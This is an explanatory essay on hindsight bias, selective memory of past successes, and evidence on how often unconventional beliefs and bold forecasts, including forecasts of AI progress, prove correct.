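This matters for outlier beliefs because people abandon many of them without any decisive test. Suppose someone was convinced for six months that a popular diet was dangerous, then read more and dropped the idea. If she now remembers having only wondered about it, she won't count it as a belief that failed. If she was late to accept an unconventional view that proved right, she may remember having held it from the start. Both mistakes make her unconventional beliefs seem right more often than they were.

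### Whether hindsight makes people overconfident

Researchers have done less than one might expect to test whether people who misremember their forecasts as accurate trust their next one too much. Silverstein (2025) says in the doctoral dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* that psychologists had long assumed, without any evidence, that hindsight bias causes later confidence.

Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which inducing hindsight bias about horse races made people more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. They also report that investment bankers with more hindsight bias earn less, but this is only a correlation, and more able bankers may also have better memories.

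In another experiment, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those told they had guessed correctly later rated themselves better judges of people in general. One correct guess between two people is very weak evidence of that, so they overreacted to success, but this effect doesn't depend on faulty memory.

Nobody has found a simple way to eliminate hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no noticeable effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it. The best-supported method is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a study of physicians who had learned the correct diagnosis of a case, those who first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed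 some. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

### When it is reasonable to revise an estimate

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019) that people who learn an event happened are often right to raise their estimate of how likely it was beforehand. The outcome is evidence about how strongly the earlier evidence supported it, and people who may have misread that earlier evidence should take the outcome into account.

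Suppose a forecaster looks at some clouds and puts the chance of rain at 60%, but thinks it equally possible that the clouds justified 40% or 80%. Then it rains. Rain is twice as likely if 80% was correct, so there is now a two-thirds chance that it was. Her best estimate of what the clouds justified rises to (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 40%), or about 67%.

Fischhoff and Beyth had already made a similar point with an urn containing an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, they should conclude that blue was somewhat more likely than they had thought. The new figure is 57% if every mixture was equally likely to begin with.

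Hedden's argument is a fair objection to some of the evidence. When Fischhoff asked students how likely a British victory had been, given the passage, those who knew that the British had won could reasonably give a higher figure, because the passage might have contained clues that they would otherwise have undervalued. Fischhoff accepted that some of the increase could be legitimate learning, but doubted that learning was the main cause. He also said there was no way to calculate the right answer for a unique event.

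But Hedden's argument doesn't excuse misreporting an earlier estimate. A forecaster who said 60% can reasonably think now that the clouds justified 67%, but she can't truthfully say that she forecast 67%. Fischhoff and Beyth asked their students to recall the figures they had given, and those figures were on paper.

Suppose a person has forgotten whether she forecast 30% or 70%, and believes that she is well calibrated. If the event happened, 70% is the better guess, because events she puts at 70% happen more often than events she puts at 30%. Guessing this way is rational, but it relies on her belief that she is accurate, so she can't count the guessed forecast as evidence of her accuracy.

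## Whether people remember their successes better than their failures

Someone who remembers each old prediction accurately can still overrate their record if mostly the correct ones come to mind. The Hacker News commenter who argued for caution thought people's memories are selective in this way.

Suppose a woman has had 40 outlier beliefs, and 4 of them, or 10%, proved right. She remembers 3 of the 4 that proved right and 9 of the 36 that proved wrong. If she judges by memory, she will think that 3 in 12 of her outlier beliefs prove right, or 25%.

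The general rule is simplest in odds:

remembered odds = true odds × (share of hits recalled ÷ share of misses recalled)

Her true odds are 4 to 36, or 1 to 9, which is a hit rate of 10%. She recalls hits at three times the rate of misses, so her remembered odds are 3 to 9, a hit rate of 25%. Only the ratio of the two recall rates matters. Someone who forgets half of her hits and half of her misses will still, on average, remember the right hit rate, so a poor memory doesn't make people overconfident unless they forget misses more often than hits.

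The recall ratio has the same effect as evidence in Bayes' rule. If the woman recalls her hits at three times the rate of her misses, she trusts her next outlier belief as if she had received 3-to-1 evidence in favour of her judgement. But only a fairly large ratio makes a poor record seem good. For a 10% hit rate to feel like 50%, she would have to recall hits at nine times the rate of misses.

The rule assumes that she forgets failures but doesn't remember them as successes. If she also misremembers 3 of her 36 misses as hits, she will count 6 hits and 9 misses and think her hit rate is 40%.

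### Store managers and their rankings

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*. They studied a chain of food and drink stores that ranked its managers, about 230 on average, every quarter. The ranking combined profits, sales growth, a mystery shopper's rating and a regional manager's assessment, and it determined a bonus typically worth about 22% of a manager's basic pay for the quarter. Each manager received the full ranking table and discussed the results with a more senior manager.

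In late 2015, 239 managers took part in the study. The researchers offered them about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and $1.50 for recalling, to within ten places, a rank they had learned roughly two months earlier. The managers couldn't look it up, and the researchers promised not to show their answers to the company.

A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth, and only about 10% predicted the bottom fifth. 47% did worse than they had predicted and 17% did better. Reasonable people with limited information could have given the same answers, as with Benoît and Dubra's drivers, so this apparent overconfidence may not be real.

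Huffman and colleagues therefore used the company's records from the previous eight quarters to forecast what managers should have expected. Of the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a higher fifth than the forecast did, 21% a lower one, and 31% the same one. A cruder forecast, which assumed that managers would finish in the fifth where they had finished most often, gave a similar result. Managers with more than two years' experience were no better at predicting their rank than newer ones, so years of quarterly feedback hadn't corrected their overconfidence.

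The managers' memories were also too favourable. Those who had ranked near the top remembered their rank quite accurately, but those further down made mistakes much more often, usually in their own favour. Overall, 56% of managers remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24% remembered a worse one. On average, they remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had.

Managers in the middle of the ranking also tended to remember ranking higher than they had. Careless guessing wouldn't explain this, because it would push the worst managers' answers up and the best managers' answers down. The managers weren't inventing their answers either, since those who had ranked higher generally remembered higher rankings.

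Managers with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident about the current quarter. When the researchers considered a manager's remembered and actual ranks together, the manager's prediction was about twice as strongly related to the remembered rank as to the actual one, as one would expect if managers based their predictions on what they remembered.

The link between memory and prediction is still only a correlation. A manager with a high opinion of herself might misremember her past rank and overestimate her future one without either mistake causing the other. The comparison between memory and the eight-quarter forecast also rests on only 75 people, though a comparison using the cruder forecast covered 128 and gave much the same result. The researchers asked each manager to recall a single rank, so the study shows that people remember bad results as better than they were,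 but not how many bad results they forget altogether.

### Bad news that fades

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2019), Florian Zimmermann, an economist at the University of Bonn, tested cause and effect by randomizing who received bad news. Students took a short intelligence test, and he assigned them to groups of ten. They estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half of their group. He then told them whether they had scored higher or lower than each of three randomly chosen group members.

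Two students with the same rank could therefore receive different news, depending on whom they were compared with. Beating two or three of the others counted as good news, and beating one or none counted as bad news. Some students revised their estimate during the same session, and others a month later.

| When students gave their new estimate | Average change after good news (points) | Average change after bad news (points) |
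|---|---|---|
| Same session | +10.8 | −14.2 |
| A month later | +11.1 | −3.8 |
| A month later, after advance notice | +12.8 | −15.8 |

Good news had the same effect a month later as on the day, but most of the effect of bad news had disappeared.

To test whether memory was responsible, Zimmermann asked another 118 students to recall the news after a month and offered €2 for a correct answer. Of those who had received good news, 91% recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. All but one of the students could repeat the news about 20 minutes after hearing it. Students who had received bad news also tended to remember beating more people than they had.

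The students don't seem to have lost the memory completely. A quarter of those who had received bad news said they couldn't recall it, compared with only 4% of those who had received good news, even though this answer earned nothing and a guess might have earned €2. To check whether people just dislike guessing, Zimmermann gave a similar memory test on three-digit numbers, and only one person in 45 said they couldn't recall.

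When he offered a different group €50, recall of bad news rose by 27 points to 77%, close to the 85% for good news. If the students who had claimed not to remember had simply guessed at random, recall would have risen by only about 6 points, so most of the improvement must have come from students who could remember the bad news when they had enough reason to try.

Advance notice also helped. In the last row of the table, students learned right after receiving the news that they would estimate their position again in a month, and that accuracy would matter. A month later, they were still taking the bad news into account. Someone who writes down a belief and the date on which they will check it may get a similar benefit, in addition to having the record.

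Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the recall experiment with students in a laboratory and with a nationally representative sample of Americans. They suspected that mood might explain the original result, because people in a good mood recall pleasant things more easily and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. To test this, they showed some of the students video clips that put them in a bad mood before asking them to recall the news.

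Students in a bad mood still remembered good news better than bad news, and so did Americans who reported relatively low moods in general. But Prati and Saucet point out that in earlier research, people with low mood remembered good and bad information about equally well, and people with clinical depression tended to remember negative information better. Someone with depression could therefore underrate their own record. If they recalled hits at half the rate of misses, a true hit rate of 20% would feel like 11%.

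### What investors remember

*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021) comes closest of these studies to measuring the two recall rates in the formula. Walters and Fernbach asked 144 investors to list from memory the ten trades that had affected their finances most in the first half of 2020, then to make the list again with their account statements open.

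They remembered 60.3% of the losing trades on their statements and 70.1% of the winning ones, so they were 1.16 times as likely to remember a winning trade. Winning trades made up 74% of all trades on the statements and, at that ratio, would make up about 77% of the remembered ones.

When the investors did recall a trade, they also remembered its return as better than it was, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Those who made one of these two mistakes were not much more likely to make the other, but investors who made either one tended to be more confident about beating the market.

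In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025) studied the same problem in a laboratory, where they knew exactly what people had seen. Participants chose between two investments and watched a series of gains and losses. A week later, those who had chosen a risky stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. Other participants recalled the results immediately, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from that of inattention.

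After a week's delay, participants' estimates of the chance that they had picked a good investment were about 8 points too high. Many also put more money into a stock that they should have abandoned based on its results. The bigger their memory error, the more likely they were to do this.

We can put these results into the formula to see what they would do to a hit rate:

| Evidence | Recall ratio | A 10% hit rate feels like | A 20% hit rate feels like |
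|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' own trades | 1.16 | 11% | 23% |
| Laboratory investments, after a week | 1.37 | 13% | 25% |
| News about an intelligence test, after a month | 1.81 | 17% | 31% |
| The woman with 40 beliefs | 3 | 25% | 43% |

The first three ratios are rough, because participants in the laboratory remembered gains that never happened in addition to forgetting losses, and each student who took the intelligence test had only one piece of news to remember. But the table suggests that selective recall distorts people's memory of their record only moderately over weeks or months. With any of the measured ratios, a person whose outlier beliefs are right 10% of the time would still know that most of them prove wrong.

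However, people often look back on outlier beliefs years later, and the distortion probably grows with time. The students remembered good and bad news equally well after 20 minutes, but not after a month. Nobody has measured the ratio after a decade.

Walters and Fernbach also tested whether correcting people's memories makes them less confident. They recruited 366 investors through online forums and randomly split them into two groups. One group looked up the returns on the two stocks that had affected their finances most in 2018. The other looked up which sectors of the economy they had invested in, which did not show how well they had done.

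Investors who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 points for those who had not. They also wanted to make fewer trades, 13 a month rather than 16. Each trade would cost an investor money if the researchers picked that investor for a follow-up study. These differences are good evidence that flattering memories cause some overconfidence. But even those who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

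Walters and Fernbach acknowledge that people who like to impress others might exaggerate both their past returns and their prospects, and that looking up disappointing returns might simply discourage investors. In their first study, they checked only two people's account statements and otherwise took investors at their word. They add that biased memory is unlikely to explain why people are too sure of trivia answers or give ranges that are too narrow, since people don't consult their past record for such questions.

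People can also overrate their record without forgetting anything, by not counting some of their failures. Many investors sell shares that have gone up and keep those that have gone down. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, found that customers of a Dutch bank who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability. The researchers think investors judge themselves by the gains and losses they have taken and ignore the losing shares they still own.

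People can avoid counting a failed prediction as a miss by insisting that it is only late, as some of Tetlock's political experts did.

### Why good outcomes are easier to remember

Many economists explain flattering memories by saying that people want to think well of themselves, either because it feels good or because it motivates them to work harder. On this view, people suppress unwelcome facts to protect their confidence.

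John Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a simpler explanation. People enjoy talking and thinking about their successes, and going over a memory makes it easier to recall later. In Conlon (2024), *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, participants listed school or college classes in which they had done well or badly, then discussed three of them with a chatbot. Conlon randomly assigned some participants to discuss only successes and others to discuss only failures.

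A week later, participants recalled 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others, a ratio of 1.57. At that ratio, if someone had one conversation about each success and none about the failures, a 10% hit rate would feel like 15%. He then asked participants to estimate what share of the classes on their original list had been successes, and paid them for accuracy.

| What participants discussed | Successes, as a share of the classes they recalled | Successes, as a share of the original list (their estimate) |
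|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 63% | 62% |
| Failures only | 42% | 45% |

Participants hardly corrected for their earlier conversations, even though they knew which classes they had discussed and could have worked out that those classes would come to mind more easily. This supports a step in the commenter's argument, that people take what they remember at face value. The studies of investors and managers can't show this directly.

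When Conlon let participants choose what to discuss, 45% chose only successes and 10% chose only failures. The rest chose a random selection. He warned half of the participants that they would later be paid for accurate estimates, but this didn't change their choices. Only about 3% of those he had warned mentioned the effect on their later memory or beliefs as a reason for their choice. Most gave other reasons, such as enjoying the subject or expecting to have more to say about it.

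Conlon accepts that people recall more accurately when the reward is higher, as the students in Bonn did, but he doesn't think this proves that they had been deceiving themselves. People who forget for innocent reasons will also try harder to remember when money is at stake. But a preference for pleasant conversation doesn't easily explain why so many of the students with bad news turned down a free guess. Both explanations may be partly right.

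Conlon also predicts that memories become rosier with age, because people have had more chances to retell the good parts. He points to surveys in which Americans of different generations tend to say the country was at its best when they were children. If this is right, someone who has been developing unconventional theories for thirty years may be a worse judge of how often they have been right than someone who started last year.

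Selective memory is not always flattering. As Gödker and colleagues explain, the economists Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack distinguish between recalling the experiences one prefers and recalling those that most resemble one's present situation, whether pleasant or not.

VoxChina's *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* reports on a large survey which found that investors recall their past experiences more positively when markets are rising, but that negative memories dominate during downturns. Their expectations rise and fall with their memories.

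If people recall what they prefer to remember, they will usually overrate their record on outlier beliefs. If they recall what resembles the present, the same person could be too bold one month and too timid the next. Someone excited about a new theory may think of the last time they felt this way and were right, while someone who has just made an embarrassing mistake may think of their other mistakes.

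### Beliefs that people ignored

The evidence so far covers things people did, such as running a store or buying shares. But people never act on many of their outlier beliefs, and it isn't obvious how they remember these. The Hacker News commenter thought people remember the good ideas they regret ignoring, while Kuhn thinks missed opportunities are largely invisible.

| | The belief was right | The belief was wrong |
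|---|---|---|
| The person acted on it | A success, which people tend to remember | A failure, which people often forget or improve |
| The person ignored it | A missed chance | A mistake avoided, which may leave little to remember |

Both claims can be true because they apply to different missed chances. A person who abandons a business idea never finds out how much money it would have made, so they can't count it as a success. But someone who nearly bought shares in a company can look up the price, and may do so for years.

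People are also more likely to hear about some outcomes than others, which can distort their sense of their hit rate before memory plays a part. Suppose a woman decided against joining 30 startups that she thought others were underrating, and 3 of them succeeded. Successful startups appear in the news, while most failed ones close quietly. If she hears what happened to 2 of the 3 successes and 9 of the 27 failures, she will know of 2 hits in 11, or 18%, when the true figure is 10%. If she then recalls hits and misses at the rates the Bonn students did, her hit rate will seem to her to be 29%.

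Research on regret partly supports the commenter. In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people tend to regret their mistaken actions more in the short term, but regret their failures to act more when they look back on their lives. People will probably think and talk often about a missed chance that still bothers them, and Conlon's experiment suggests that this will make it easier to recall.

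But a lasting regret isn't the same as a well-remembered prediction. People often regret not continuing their education, for example, which has little to do with disagreeing with experts. They can also regret a chance that would have come to nothing. Someone who wishes he had started a restaurant in 2005 may picture a busy one, although many restaurants close within a few years. If he remembers it as a good idea that he was too timid to follow, he may be counting an idea that would have failed as a success.

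It is less clear how the desire for a good self-image would affect memories of ignored beliefs. Gödker and colleagues found that people remembered their investments too favourably if they had chosen them, but not if they had received them at random. Someone who had a bad idea and dropped it has no bad choice to hide, so they may have less reason to suppress the memory. They could still forget the idea because nothing came of it.

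A missed chance can be both flattering and embarrassing. Someone who thought in 2010 that Bitcoin would become valuable, but bought none, can be proud of the foresight or ashamed of not acting on it. A theory that people remember what makes them feel good therefore doesn't clearly predict whether this person will remember the belief.

Public failures may also be memorable, which would make people underrate their record. If someone announces that the stock market will crash by Christmas and it doesn't, colleagues may bring it up for years. In Zimmermann's experiment, students who had received bad news also remembered less about the intelligence test, but they remembered unrelated parts of the session as well as the other students did. He suggests that people suppress an unpleasant memory partly by avoiding reminders of it. That would be difficult if colleagues kept bringing up the failure.

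Suppose a pundit makes ten bold public predictions and two prove right. If his critics make sure he remembers all eight failures, but he remembers only one success, his hit rate will feel like 11% instead of 20%.

However, the store managers give some reason to doubt that publicity is enough. The company circulated every manager's rank, and the managers discussed their results with a superior, yet two months later they still remembered their ranks too favourably. A rank is easy to misremember, because someone who came 150th can recall coming 110th without contradicting anything obvious. A failed prediction of a crash is harder to misremember favourably, because the person would have to forget the prediction or remember it as vaguer than it was.

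Nobody seems to have directly measured whether people recall their outlier beliefs that proved right better than those that proved wrong. The commenter's claim is therefore an inference from studies of rankings, test results, trades and school classes. The inference is reasonable because these studies used different methods and most found a bias in the same direction. But they tested people's memory of how well they had done, which is different from memory of an outlier belief that someone never acted on.

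Researchers could test the claim with people who have posted their opinions online for years. They could ask each person to list the unconventional predictions they remember making, including any they did nothing about, and then search the person's old posts for any they left out. That would give separate recall rates for correct and incorrect predictions, though only for beliefs people were willing to post.

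## How often outlier beliefs prove right

Most people hold too few outlier beliefs to learn much from their own record, so even someone who remembered all of theirs perfectly would find it useful to know how other people's turn out. Nobody can say how often outlier beliefs prove right overall, because that would take a full list of them, and failures leave fewer traces than successes. Researchers have checked some kinds of unusual belief, though, and the results vary widely.

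### Forecasters who predict extreme events

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model, then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Nora and Paul, make predictions about the same 100 quarters, 10 of which contain an extreme event. Nora predicts an extreme event 4 times and is right twice. Paul predicts one 40 times and is right 4 times. Paul has twice as many successes, so journalists will probably call him, but only a tenth of his predictions come true, compared with half of Nora's. Nora is wrong about 10 quarters (2 false alarms and 8 missed events), while Paul is wrong about 42 (36 false alarms and 6 missed events).

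Denrell and Fang think that forecasters like Paul overreact to what they see. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they found that people who consider all the available information rarely make extreme predictions, because extreme outcomes are rare, while people who go by gut instinct make them more often.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose new products get a success score that averages 100, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about 2% of products score above 130. Before each launch, forecasters see a clue, such as the reactions of a few customers. The clue equals the eventual score plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 15. An impressive clue is therefore partly luck, and the best forecast is halfway between the clue and 100. After a clue of 140, a careful forecaster says 120, while one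 who overreacts says 140. Here is how they would do on 10,000 products, of which 228 score above 130:

| Forecaster | Times they predicted a score above 130 | Times they were right | Share right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 11 points |
| Overreacting | 786 | 144 | 18% | 15 points |

The overreacting forecaster foresees 63% of the biggest successes and the careful one only 6%, but the careful one's forecasts are better overall. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a huge success is about ten times as likely to be the overreacting type as the careful type.

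This conclusion changes if we also know how many extreme predictions the person has made. In the same model, a careful forecaster is about 2.5 times as likely as an overreacting one to get two right out of four, as Nora did. Denrell goes further in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), a Harvard Business Review interview, and says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. That is a reasonable guess about someone whose failures we haven't seen, but not about Nora, because we know how many of her predictions failed.

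The Wall Street Journal data were three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, according to an unsigned critique on the investment blog Daily Speculations. Forecasters who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

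One of the forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of the others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had plenty of money to spend. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The laboratory experiments gave similar results. The people who made wild but successful bets were the worst predictors on average. Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, quotes him as saying that these people tended to tolerate risk and not to conform.

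According to the critique, the way Denrell and Fang measured success guaranteed their result, since anyone who often strays far from the average will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also make larger errors. That is true, but it is also why counting successes misleads people. The critique's objection to the data is stronger. The survey covered only three years, and because all the forecasters predicted the same few figures, it contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

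Some bold forecasters may know that they are exaggerating. Denrell mentions television pundits, who gain more from an outrageous prediction than from an accurate one. Competition may also encourage exaggeration, because someone who always gives the consensus figure will rarely come first out of 55. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, a 2007 game theory paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler concluded that forecasters who want to beat each other have good reason to state extreme probabilities, even if this makes them less accurate.

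### People who reject a scientific consensus

In *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues found that the members of the public who most strongly opposed a scientific consensus thought they knew the most about the subject but knew the least.

*Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes the five studies. In the first two, 3,249 American adults each gave their opinion on one of seven subjects: climate change, genetically modified food, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. They rated their understanding of it on a scale from "vague" to "thorough", then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have eight legs.

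Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) points out that the knowledge test used facts that hardly anyone disputes, so people weren't counted as ignorant merely for rejecting the consensus. An opponent of nuclear power may be right about nuclear power, but someone who thinks that all radioactivity is man-made doesn't know much about the subject.

Light and colleagues also checked whether people were just boasting. In the third study, 1,173 people could take a small guaranteed payment or try for a larger one by betting that they would score above average on the test. Stronger opponents of the consensus bet more often and earned less. In the fourth, run in July 2020 before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, the people least willing to be vaccinated tended to claim a better understanding of how a vaccine would work.

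The pattern didn't hold for climate change, and it was weaker on politically divisive subjects. In *Knowledge Overconfidence*, a biochemist who writes as KLG (2022) also criticizes Light and colleagues for plotting trend lines without the individual answers. KLG fitted equally neat lines to similar data of his own and found that they predicted almost nothing about any one person. So the studies may describe the average dissenter well but be a poor guide to any particular one.

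They also left out everyone who fully agreed with the consensus. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) included these people in a survey of just over 2,000 British adults about genetics. Both the strongest supporters and the strongest critics were more confident than people in the middle that they understood the science, but only the supporters did understand it. The link between confidence and strength of opinion was modest, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.30 on two questions. Only 47 people took the most critical position on the first question, and 29 on the second.

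Fonseca and colleagues note that dissenters aren't necessarily bad at reasoning. Someone who believes that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes could sensibly worry about eating them. A person who reasons well from a false belief may feel as sure as an expert.

The study by Light and colleagues suggests that most people who reject a consensus backed by a great deal of evidence lack the knowledge to find a real mistake in it. It doesn't show how often dissenters turn out to be right, because the researchers chose only subjects with such a consensus and took the consensus as correct. Experts who dissent within their own field are a different group, and the researchers didn't study them separately. Amateurs can easily check which group they resemble by taking a basic test on the subject before trusting their objection to it.

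### Futurists and the rules for scoring them

Some futurists make unusual predictions for a living. By 2022, the programmer Dan Luu had scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, using those whose dates had passed. Of the futurists he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%.

Kurzweil's admirers give a much higher figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had proved correct and that another 12 were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu got his 7% by scoring the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited.

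Most differences between scorers are smaller. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full.

Vague predictions are harder to score than partly correct ones. Luu didn't score Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could have proved them wrong. Luu also couldn't give a meaningful score to John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler, two of the best-known futurists, because they made so few definite predictions. Counting their vague claims as correct would have rewarded them for making claims that couldn't be tested.

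A high score can also mean that someone made only safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% in Luu's review, mostly by taking the other side when people made rash bets on outlier beliefs.

So a hit rate needs a benchmark. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky judged the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke more kindly than Luu judged the futurists, and acknowledged that no clear number separates a fine record from a bad one. Brier scores provide a benchmark if people state probabilities. Suppose someone assigns each of their outlier beliefs a probability of *p*, and the experts assign each a lower probability, *q*. The person scores better than the experts if the share of those beliefs that proves true is above the midpoint between *q* and *p*.

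| The person says | The experts say | Share that must prove true for the person to score better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | More than 45.5% |
| 60% | 10% | More than 35% |
| 15% | 1% | More than 8% |

A record of 10% right, like Dixon's, would be excellent for someone who had given those claims a 15% chance when experts gave them 1%, but terrible for someone who had given them a 90% chance. Futurists seldom state probabilities, but they tend to write as though they were sure.

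### When the minority is right

Sometimes most people are wrong and a minority knows the right answer. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to identify some of these cases without knowing the answer in advance.

"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" describes a method that asks people for their answer to a question and for the share of other people they expect to agree. One of the paper's questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 people in 100 say yes and expect 75% of others to say yes. The other 35 know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that it is easy to get wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, the group expects 73% to say yes and 27% to say no. Because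 35% actually say no, that answer is more popular than people expected, and the method picks it.

The method works because people who know the right answer often know about the common mistake too, while those who make the mistake are unaware of it. Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than taking the majority answer.

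The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, so it doesn't favour minority views in general. If 6% of people think the moon landings were faked, and the average guess is that 10% do, the method rejects that answer because it is less popular than expected. Conspiracy theorists also know what most people think, so being able to describe the majority view isn't enough to show that a minority is right.

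A single person with an unusual belief can't run this survey, but they can similarly ask whether the people who disagree know the reason for it and reject it, or have never come across it. A student who thinks one simple argument settles the minimum wage is disagreeing with economists who learned that argument long ago. Someone who grew up in Harrisburg, by contrast, has a reason that the people who disagree have never come across.

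### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting AI is a recent field in which people who stayed near the consensus did badly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

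| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026, many of them from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

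Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

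The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something similar in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

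Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low test scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like going from 10% to 12%.

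Forecasting midway between two trends was reasonable when he didn't know which would continue, because it would have limited his error if the faster one had stopped. But forecasters who do this will look too timid whenever the faster trend continues, and one such case isn't enough to show that they should have been bolder from the start.

The consensus was right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But the forecasters underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

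AI forecasters haven't always erred towards caution. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Adjusting the 2022 forecasts towards slower progress on the basis of that record would have made them less accurate.

Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI partly because they expected more progress, but expecting more progress made them less accurate on some other technologies. In the same tournament, specialists' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.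 Specialists may simply be more hopeful about the technologies they study. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The AI results also provide less evidence than the number of tests suggests, because better models raised the scores on nearly all of them at once. Someone who correctly expected fast progress was right about many questions for the same reason, so those correct predictions are closer to one successful outlier belief than to a dozen.

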